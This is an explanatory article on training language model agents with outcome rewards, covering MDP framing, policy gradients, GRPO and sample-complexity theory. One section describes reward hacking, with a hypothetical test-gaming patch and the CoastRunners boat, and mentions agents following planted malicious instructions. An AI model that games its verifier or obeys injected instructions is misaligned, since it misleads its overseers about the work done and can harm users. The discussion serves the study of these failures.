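# Reinforcement learning from outcomes for language model agents

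## How an agent is trained on the results of its actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A language model agent is a large language model (the text-predicting network behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. Developers can train such an agent by letting it work through whole tasks and rewarding good results, such as code that passes its tests.

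In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning on human judgements to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that rewards for correct final answers can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Developers then applied reinforcement learning to coding agents. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the computation developers use for reinforcement learning kept growing fast as reasoning models turned into agents.

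### One bug report, one score

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a coding agent in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. One of its tasks comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had made a dataset of ten rows and removed the first row by overwriting the stored data with `set_shard()`, but `get_shape()` still returned a size of ten rows. The project's developers fixed the bug by adding one line.

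The agent starts with the bug report and a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds a copy of the project. It can run shell commands, search and edit files, and call `submit` when it has finished. In one attempt, the agent might search for `get_shape`, open the file that defines it, and write a short script that repeats the user's steps. The script prints ten rows, which reproduces the bug. The agent edits the file, runs the script again, sees nine rows, and submits. The training system runs its own test on the edited code only after the agent submits, and returns a score of 1 if the test passes or 0 if it fails.

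The environment is the sandbox and the tools that act on it. A turn is one command and its output, and a trajectory (or rollout) is the full record of the attempt, from bug report to score. The test is the verifier, which turns a result into a reward. This reward is called an outcome reward because it depends on the final result and arrives once. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives every possible command a probability in a given situation.

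Golubev and colleagues selected 7,249 tasks of this kind and let the agent make ten attempts at each task they sampled. An update rule then made commands in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The reward combined the test result with a penalty for long attempts. The penalty started after ten turns and grew linearly to one point at the turn limit, which was 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. In the first stage, a correct fix after 25 turns therefore earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one on the fortieth turn earned 0, the same as a quick failure.

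The agent started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with public weights. With one attempt at each problem, it solved 11 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, which mainly taught it to format commands properly, raised that to 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39 per cent.

### States, observations and actions

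The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward rule, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The word "Markov" marks an assumption. The current state and action fix the odds of everything that comes next, so knowledge of the earlier past would add nothing. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is

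Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

A coding agent sees only what its commands print, not the state itself. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The parts of a POMDP map onto the DeepChem task as follows.

| Part | In the coding task |
|---|---|
| State | All files, source code and running processes in the sandbox, most of them out of the agent's sight |
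| Observation | First the bug report, then the output, error messages and exit code of each command |
| Action | One command, with any reasoning the model writes before it |
| Transition | What the command does to the sandbox: an edit changes a file, a search leaves the files as they were |
| Reward | 0 on every turn before the last; at the end 1 or 0, less the penalty for length |
| Policy | The language model, which gives each possible command a probability |

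Since the state is hidden, the policy bases each action on the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which contains every observation o and action a so far. In the example, the agent at first has only the report and does not know which file holds the bug. Each search narrows the possibilities.

Other researchers avoid the hidden state by redefining the term. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the state as the agent's whole context so far, meaning the prompt plus every tool call and its output. The policy then has access to the full state by definition, so the coding agent fits an ordinary MDP. This definition is legitimate and often convenient. The paper also treats transitions as deterministic, because the next context is just the old one with a command and its output attached. That holds once the output is known, but the transition is random if the output can vary, as when a command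 queries a web server and gets different results on different days. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes deterministic transitions, which is reasonable for one of its test cases, a text adventure game in which the agent types "go south" and reads a description of the next place. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, includes the outside environment in the state alongside the text and allows tool results to vary by chance, which fits real software better. Golubev and colleagues encountered this variation in practice. They ran the tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results, which were mostly due to calls to external services or rounding errors.

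The choice of state also determines what the reward measures. Golubev and colleagues define the reward on the hidden state, since the tests run on the files the agent leaves behind. If the state is the transcript, the reward is a score for a text. The two rewards agree as long as the transcript determines the files, but the POMDP version makes it explicit that the verifier examines part of the environment.

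### Tokens and turns

A language model writes its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token. "Action" can therefore mean two things. In the token view, each token is an action and the state is the text before it. In the turn view, the action is the complete output, such as a tool call.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define the two side by side. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

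π(aₜ | hₜ) = π(aₜ,₁ | hₜ) × π(aₜ,₂ | hₜ, aₜ,₁) × …

If a command consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the command's probability is their product, 0.36. Ren and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a complete trajectory has the same probability and the same return whether each token or each turn counts as an action, so a policy that is best in one view is also best in the other. The views differ in how they divide credit for a result. An attempt at a software task may contain thousands of token actions but at most a few dozen turn actions, and the designer of a training method has to choose whether to assign credit to tokens or to turns.

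The environment reacts only to whole turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* therefore assigns the reward for each turn to the token that ends it, since a command runs only when it is complete. The trajectory also contains tool outputs, which the model did not write. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) exclude these tokens from the update, so that the model learns which commands to give without learning to imitate the tools' replies.

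Some evidence suggests that turns are the more natural unit. Ren and colleagues trained a search agent together with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from any point in the transcript. Across 2,048 trajectories, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's predictions within a trajectory. These predictions come from one run of one agent, and a critic can be wrong about the true chance of success. Still, one would expect this pattern if information from outside the agent, such as a search result, can change the chance of success more than the next word of a query does.

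The token view can also make a problem look more sequential than it is. When a model answers a mathematics question without tools, each state consists of the question plus the tokens the model has chosen so far. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that if the training method also spreads the final reward evenly over those tokens, the many-step MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner sees a situation, picks one option and receives a reward. Here, the option is an entire answer. In their experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own answers, marked right or wrong, worked about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method.

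Their argument assumes that the states contain only the model's own output and that every token gets equal credit. Tool use violates only the first assumption. After a search command, the environment adds text that the model did not choose, and good later decisions depend on that text. Golubev and colleagues still give every token in a trajectory the same credit, so their update treats the whole trajectory much as a bandit method would treat one answer, even though their agent faces a sequential problem.

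### Training on preferences

For most chatbot requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers can't run a program to check whether the response is good. Instead, they have a person or another model read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Preference-based training turns these choices into a training signal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the first stage fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ is

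P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison, while a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of winning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with high scores. A KL penalty limits how far the model changes by growing as it diverges from a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

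Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the model's own probabilities to score responses instead of a separate reward model. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes it as RLHF recast as a classification task in which the model, given a pair of responses, should make the preferred one more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. In theory, DPO solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF with a KL penalty, but *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) notes that results can differ in practice with the task and the details of optimisation.

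### One contrast that contains two

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, gives the most explicit account of how agent training differs from this. It describes both kinds of training as decision processes and compares their parts.

One account describes preference-based training as a degenerate Markov decision process (MDP) with a single step, and agent training as a partially observable MDP (POMDP) with many steps. In preference-based training, the prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after the model writes one text. That text receives a single score, and training maximises the expected score, E[r(a)]. In agent training, the state changes as the agent acts, the agent observes it only partially, and it can call tools as well as write text. Rewards may come at the end or along the way,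 and training maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over a trajectory, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

This contrast accurately describes InstructGPT and the DeepChem agent, but as a general division it merges the question of where the reward comes from with the question of how many times the model acts before receiving it. Zhang and colleagues count training with a rule-based verifier, such as the one DeepSeek used for R1, as preference-based, although a program that compares a number with the known answer doesn't measure anyone's preference. R1's mathematics training has a single step, like RLHF, but its reward comes from the same kind of source as the coding agent's. Yang and colleagues keep the two questions separate in their survey, treating the reward function as one design choice and the state and action spaces as others.

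Multi-turn training can also use preferences, which fills the fourth cell and suggests that the questions are separate. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) train on comparisons between two complete conversations.

| Source of the reward | One response | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's comparison | InstructGPT and DPO: a judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt | Lang and colleagues: a judge compares two conversations; Agarwal and colleagues: a model compares two trajectories with tool calls |
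| A check of the result | DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics: a program compares the final answer with the known one | Golubev and colleagues: a test runs on the code the agent leaves behind |

The cells describe stages of training, not models. For example, Lambert recounts that DeepSeek-R1's last round of training combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. The rows also overlap somewhat, because a language model can act as a verifier and judge whether a result is correct.

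Lang and colleagues explain why judges in multi-turn preference training should see whole conversations. A chatbot that lacks information can either answer at once or ask the user a question. A judge who sees only that turn will find it hard to say which is better, because that depends on how the conversation continues. Lang and colleagues' method beat versions that judged single turns in a simulation with a teacher and a student. In a second simulation, in which a car dealer tries to raise the sale price, training on preferences alone did as well as training on the price itself.

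Agarwal and colleagues applied the approach to tool use. Their agent makes four attempts at a task, and a language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt's score is its number of wins, from 0 to 3. A group-relative method then updates the agent by comparing each attempt's score with those of the whole group. Golubev and colleagues apply the same family of methods to test results, so the algorithm does not determine which row a training run belongs to. After training, the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on a test of harmful tasks. Another model, Phi-4, refused 19 per cent of harmless requests, down from 43, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The researchers also taught the models a new routine of checking before acting, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of pairwise judging.

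DPO also extends to trajectories, though with some difficulty. The single-turn derivation relies on a normalising term that cancels out because it is the same for both responses, and *Beyond Single-Turn* points out that this term no longer cancels over several turns. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) adds that a preference between two whole trajectories is coarse guidance, because it does not show which turn made the difference. Outcome rewards have the same weakness, which applies to the whole right-hand column of the table, whatever the source of the reward. Work on trajectory preferences has continued with *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better of two full trajectories with tool calls.

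Whether training has "one step", as in the comparison, depends on how the process is described. The original derivation of DPO treated a response as a single action, but *From r to Q* (2024) derives the same method in a token-level MDP with many steps. Under either description, something outside the model either intervenes before the reward or does not. Lang and colleagues use this as their criterion, saying that true multi-turn training has to deal with text between the agent's turns that the agent cannot control. Discounting, which is also in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, separates the two kinds of training less clearly than it appears to in the formulas. Zhang and colleagues require γ below 1 for agents, but Ren and colleagues set it to 1, and Golubev and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting. A factor of 0.99 per turn would reduce a reward after 80 turns to about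 45% of its value.

### What the reward leaves open

The difference between preference training and outcome training matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Preference training scores how a response looks to a judge, while outcome training scores the result of the agent's actions. A coding agent gets full marks for an ugly patch if it passes the test, and none for a patch that fails, however polished the explanation. This removes one weakness of preference training, because flattery can't change the result of a unit test. It also means that nobody assesses how the agent got the result.

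Scoring only the outcome leaves the steps before it unexamined. For a mathematics question those steps are only text, but an agent's steps include commands that can delete files or send data to strangers. Agarwal and colleagues describe two agents that meet a malicious instruction planted in a web page or tool output. One refuses immediately, and the other follows the instruction for several steps before stopping. Their end states may look alike, in which case a score based only on the end state would not distinguish them. A judge who reads both trajectories can prefer the early refusal, but only if the judge notices the difference.

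The DeepChem task shows that a verifier can leave a lot unchecked even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Its record lists one test that must change from failing to passing, and no existing tests that must keep passing. The test builds a dataset of ten rows, removes the first and checks for nine, which is almost exactly the example in the bug report. A patch that subtracted one from the reported row count after every call to `set_shard()` would pass and receive the same reward as the real fix. So would a patch that repaired this function but broke an unrelated one. Golubev and colleagues instruct the agent to write general solutions and leave existing tests alone, but the reward formula includes neither requirement.

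The formula also gives no reward for giving up. A wrong patch and no patch both score 0, so an agent with a 5 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05 if it submits and 0 if it gives up. Golubev and colleagues observe that such a reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", and suggest training it to state its confidence so that it can abstain.

Reward hacking means obtaining reward through a flaw in the verifier or the environment without doing the task as intended. The patch that subtracts one would be a clear example. Submitting a solution that is unlikely to work would not count as reward hacking, because the agent is still attempting the task, even if a user would have preferred to hear that it was stuck.

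The standard example predates language model agents. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

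DeepMind (2020) explains the behaviour as a fault of reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards on the way to a goal. Unless such rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they made circling better than racing. The 2016 account instead attributes the behaviour to the habit of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" for what people want. Using only an outcome reward avoids faulty shaping, since a boat rewarded only for finishing the race would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon. But the outcome reward can itself be a faulty proxy, as the one-test verifier in the DeepChem task shows. OpenAI suggested human feedback on whole episodes as one remedy, which would move the boat from the lower row of the table to the upper one. Rewarding only the finish can also make learning harder, because a boat that steers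 at random may never reach the line and so never receive a reward to learn from.

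## What mathematics says about learning from one final reward

Even when an agent succeeds, it receives only one number for a long series of commands. Mathematics can establish how training turns that number into changes to the model, why those changes are noisy, and how many attempts a learner needs. These results are certain where their assumptions hold, but several of those assumptions fail for language model agents.

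### From a score to an update

Let θ stand for the model's weights and R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ, which for a coding agent is just the final score. Training aims to raise the expected return, the average of R(τ) over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the model and the environment take turns:

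P(τ) = p(o₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × p(o₁ | h₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × …

Each π is the model's probability for a command, given the history up to then. Each p is the environment's probability for an output, and one last factor of this kind covers the verifier's score. To improve J, an algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, which gives the effect on J of a small change in each weight. A rule of calculus, ∇P = P ∇log P, turns this gradient into an average that a developer can estimate by running the agent:

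∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The logarithm splits the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. What remains is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(τ) × (∇log π(a₀ | h₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | h₁) + …)]

A training system for the DeepChem task can therefore run each edit and record what Python prints, without having to predict it. The environment still affects learning because it determines which trajectories occur, but nobody has to write down its probabilities. The verifier can be any program that returns a number. Zhang and colleagues treat this estimator, known since 1992 as REINFORCE, as the foundation of the later methods.

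Each term ∇log π is a change to the weights that makes one action more likely. The formula multiplies every term in a trajectory by the same return. A standard refinement multiplies each term by only the sum of the rewards that arrive after its action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. This changes nothing when there is a single undiscounted reward at the end, because the same reward follows every action.

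If the reward is 1 or 0, failed attempts also drop out of the formula. As a result, policy gradient without a KL penalty has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* for a model that learns to find paths through a graph. The result fits the finding of Samineni and colleagues that repeated fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on short problems. Unlike fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, policy gradient has the model generate new attempts as it improves, so it can find solutions that the dataset lacks. Wang and colleagues also find that the model's outputs keep getting less varied, even after it solves every training problem. A KL penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy somewhat.

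### Why long attempts are noisy

Suppose the agent searches with probability 0.6 or edits with probability 0.4 at some point, and a single weight sets the log-odds of searching. The push on that weight is +0.4 if the agent searches and −0.6 if it edits, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The average is zero for any set of actions because probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely must make others less likely. All the useful information therefore comes from how the pushes relate to the returns.

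In any one trajectory the pushes don't cancel exactly, and their sum drifts like a random walk, as Li, Xu and colleagues explain in *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026). With a hundred times as many decisions of the same kind, the sum has a hundred times the variance, so its typical size is ten times as large. If only one of those decisions determined the result, its contribution would stay the same while the noise around it grew tenfold. Averaging the noise down to its earlier level would take about a hundred times as many attempts.

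*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same roughly linear growth in variance with length, measured by the number of actions the agent takes, which can be far more than the task requires. Instead of policy gradient, it uses an evolution strategy, which randomly perturbs the model's weights once per trajectory and uses the returns to tell which perturbations helped. This prevents noise from individual actions from building up, though long tasks can still be harder because successes become rarer.

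*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that no general formula gives the variance from the length alone, and the example of searching and editing shows one reason. A choice between two options with probabilities q and 1 − q adds a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even choice but only about 0.01 when one option has a probability of 99 per cent. A thousand near-certain tokens therefore add about as much variance as forty even choices. An agent's transcript contains many near-certain tokens, such as those in the second half of a file name.

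The estimate is even noisier when success is rare. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) measures this with the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of an estimate's mean divided by its standard deviation. With a reward of 1 or 0 and nothing subtracted from it, an attempt contributes only if it succeeds, so the ratio for one attempt can't exceed √(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. When p is 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.1, and it takes roughly a hundred attempts for their average to reach a ratio of 1. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. *h1* (2025) models a task as a chain in which every step has to be correct. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete 40 steps 13 per cent of the time and 80 steps less than 2 per cent of the time.

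### What a baseline does

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the return R and multiply the pushes by R − b. The pushes average zero, so b times the pushes also averages zero as long as b doesn't depend on the action, and the estimate stays correct on average. The baseline also lets the model learn from failures, because an attempt that does worse than expected now makes its actions less likely.

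If the size of the pushes is unrelated to the result, the noise grows with the average of (R − b)², and a constant baseline b removes a smaller share of it on harder tasks. For a task that the agent solves 90 per cent of the time, setting b to 0.9 instead of 0 reduces that average from 0.90 to 0.09. For a task it solves 5 per cent of the time, the best constant, 0.05, reduces the average only from 0.05 to 0.0475.

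In practice, the size of the pushes varies between attempts. Li and colleagues show that the best single baseline in this case is an average of the returns, weighted by the squared size of each attempt's total push. They extended the idea to a separate baseline for each token position. On reasoning tasks with and without tools, their method with 4 attempts per problem matched the results of 32 attempts and used over 65 per cent fewer tokens.

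A fixed baseline also becomes outdated during an attempt. The agent may have a 5 per cent chance of success at the start of the DeepChem task and a 60 per cent chance after it has found the faulty function. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that a single average per task works well enough for one response but poorly for long attempts with tools, where the expected return changes from turn to turn.

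### PPO and GRPO

Trajectories are slow to collect, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, corrects for this with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and limits how far that ratio can usefully move:

ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

L = E[min(ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)]

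Here Aₜ is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a command's old probability is 0.10, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. The probability can still move past these limits, because updates for other commands change the same weights.

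In PPO a critic supplies the baseline, so Aₜ = R − V(hₜ), where V(hₜ) is the critic's prediction of the final reward at that point. If an attempt passes its test (R = 1), commands the agent gave when the critic predicted 0.05 receive an advantage of 0.95, and those it gave after the prediction rose to 0.60 receive 0.40. An accurate critic therefore assigns different credit to different parts of an attempt. But the critic is often about as large as the model, and *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that its predictions are hard to get right when responses are long.

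Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with the critic. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

This number replaces Aₜ in the clipped objective for every token of attempt i. The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, so it depends slightly on the actions. Li and colleagues put the resulting bias at order 1/G and consider it negligible. Subtracting the mean, on its own, multiplies the expected gradient by exactly (G − 1)/G, or seven-eighths for a group of eight. This makes the update smaller without changing its direction.

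### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose eight attempts at the DeepChem task produce two successes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

Every token the model wrote in a successful attempt gets +1.73, including those for a pointless search or a deletion that happened to do no harm. If the model finds the right file and reproduces the bug but fails because of one wrong edit, every token it wrote in that attempt gets −0.58, so the update discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

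The method relies on averaging to separate useful commands from useless ones. A useless command might appear in one of the two successes and three of the six failures. Its advantages add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A useful command that appears in both successes and three failures gets a total of +1.73. With so few attempts, chance can easily hide this difference. A useless command that happens to appear in both successes and only one failure gets +2.89, more than the useful one. Such accidents even out over many groups, but that requires many more attempts. Methods that score individual steps try to reduce the number needed.

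If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A length penalty like that of Golubev and colleagues breaks the tie, but the rewards then differ only because of length, so the model can learn only from length. For pure pass-or-fail rewards, if p is the success rate and G is the group size, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

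| Success rate | Chance that 8 attempts are mixed | Chance that 32 attempts are mixed | Average information in one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% | 0.72 bits |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 0.29 bits |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 0.08 bits |

Larger groups don't remove the difficulty. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a group of 32 attempts has a 28 per cent chance of containing both successes and failures. Splitting the same 32 attempts into four groups of 8 yields an average of 0.31 such mixed groups. Either way, the agent needs about a hundred attempts per success.

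### One bit per attempt

The last column of the table follows from information theory. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this limit to whole training runs. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 that used only reinforcement learning, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts.

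Thinking Machines tested a prediction based on this argument. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest version for a model with 8 billion weights adds about 3 million, almost ten times the number of bits in the 320,000 attempts. It did as well as training all the weights in reinforcement learning on mathematics. That agrees with the bit count, although so few weights could also be enough because the useful change is simple.

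According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, research agents work for 5 to 30 minutes per task and leave logs of tool calls and errors, which could show where and why an attempt failed. Training reduces all of this to one number, the reward. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns from every token of its text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes it as a puzzle that reinforcement learning works with one bit of feedback for what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens.

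Learning from one final reward can work partly because the model knows a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze a simplified language model that writes N tokens, each from k options, with exactly one correct response per prompt. If the model initially gives the correct response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can raise that to nearly 1 with a number of attempts that grows like 1/α. A model that solves a problem one time in ten therefore needs few attempts, but one that guesses at random has α = 1/kᴺ, which is about one in a million for 20 tokens with two options each. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of attempts grows exponentially with N for any method that uses only outcome rewards. If the learner also gets process rewards, which tell it after each token whether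 the response is correct so far, the number grows only in proportion to N. In their simulation, problems that the model had almost no initial chance of solving stayed at zero success with outcome rewards but improved with process rewards.

### What a reward for every step would save

Theorists measure how much harder it is to learn from one final reward than from a reward at each step by comparing sample complexity, the number of trajectories a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best possible return. The standard analysis assumes that each of H steps has its own reward and that the return is their sum. It compares a learner that observes all H rewards with one that observes only the sum.

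Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of trajectories and can't collect more. They prove that seeing only the sum of each trajectory's rewards, instead of the reward at every step, increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps H (such as H² or H³, not 2ᴴ). The main assumption, called coverage, is that any situation and action that a candidate policy reaches often also occurs reasonably often in the data. The data don't need to contain whole trajectories like those of a better policy. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, all routes pass through the same 20 situations, and the data come from random choices. Each correct action then appears in about half the trajectories, although only about one trajectory in a million contains all 20.

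The method finds step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then gives these estimates to an ordinary algorithm. The estimates could match the totals and still be wrong if their errors cancel, for example if one is 0.3 too high early on and another is 0.3 too low later. Situations that several routes reach limit this. Suppose the error is +0.3 on one route to a situation and −0.3 on another. The same steps can follow either route, and their error cannot cancel both. If the totals fit, the summed error before a shared situation must therefore be nearly the same on every route to it, and the summed error after it must be nearly the same on every route onward.

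*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) determines the size of the polynomial factor. With step rewards between 0 and 1, learning from their sum takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, one factor of H more than the known lower bound of H³/ε² for learning from step rewards. Ren and Xie assume that the data cover the best policy and that the learner's candidate functions include the true rewards and can represent the values it needs. Their matching lower bound uses a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in which state comes next, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one. To judge a single action, the learner has to detect its small contribution to a total that may carry noise on the scale of the whole task.

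A bound that is polynomial in the number of steps H can still be large. For an agent that takes 80 turns, one extra factor of H multiplies the bound by 80, or by thousands if every token counts as a step.

In online learning the agent collects its own data, as in the training of Golubev and colleagues. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, also find near-equivalence in this setting, within about a factor of H of a leading algorithm that uses step rewards. Instead of coverage, they assume bounded coverability, which means that a single collection of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do, even if the learner doesn't have that collection. Coverability is a property of the environment, and it is bounded if different policies keep reaching the same limited set of situations.

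The learner must still explore carefully. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the true rewards are 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. Suppose the learner instead estimates 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. The true and estimated rewards both total 0.39 for B, so the learner will keep choosing B, keep receiving 0.39, and never find out that A gives 0.40. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating rewards and long-term values together and trying the most promising combination that fits the data.

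All three analyses extend to comparisons between two trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model. The dependence on H is the same, up to constants that depend on the preference model. These analyses suggest that learning from a judge's choice between two attempts is not fundamentally worse than learning from a numerical score for each.

### When the total hides the answer

Chen and colleagues also construct a task of only two steps in which the gap is exponential. The correct answer is a hidden direction v in a space with d dimensions. The agent chooses a direction a, and the closeness of the two, written a·v, affects both rewards:

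first reward = ⅓ (1 + a·v + bonus)

second reward = ⅓ (1 − a·v)

total = ⅔ + ⅓ bonus

The bonus is zero unless a is exactly v. The first reward rises as the guess gets closer to v, so a learner who sees it can tell whether each guess is an improvement, and needs a number of attempts that grows like d². The second reward falls by the same amount, so every wrong guess has the same average total, two-thirds. A learner who sees only the total has to try directions one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and the construction allows about 600 million of them in 100 dimensions.

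This is consistent with the near-equivalence result, which assumes bounded coverability, a condition this environment doesn't meet. Each direction leads to its own situation, and there are hundreds of millions of them, too many for a dataset of reasonable size to cover. Step rewards still help because they follow a simple pattern across directions, so one guess gives information about the other directions, but adding the rewards up destroys that pattern.

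Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can also be exponential when the reward is 1 only if every step succeeds. A learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even if the data cover each step well. If each step has one right and one wrong action and the actions in the data were chosen at random, almost every trajectory scores 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty. The positive results don't apply because they assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, and here it is a product.

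Giving every step except the last a reward of 0 turns the product into a sum. The situation at each step must then record whether the agent has made a mistake so far. But random data almost never contain the situation "twenty steps and no mistake", so coverage fails. The rewritten version also describes the coding agent better. The agent's test produces no hidden step rewards, so a learner who saw every reward would see only zeros and the final score. In practice, process supervision adds new information, such as a judge's opinion of each command, and the equivalence theorems don't show that this information is worthless.

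If the state is the whole transcript, two different histories never lead to the same state, so the shared situations in the proof by Jia and colleagues disappear. They note that when actions are tokens and the state is the full context, covering every state and action amounts to covering every trajectory. The theorem remains true, but the coverage it requires can be exponentially hard to obtain. If the state is instead the contents of the sandbox, many histories lead to the same files, but the theorem assumes that the agent can observe the state directly, and here it can't.

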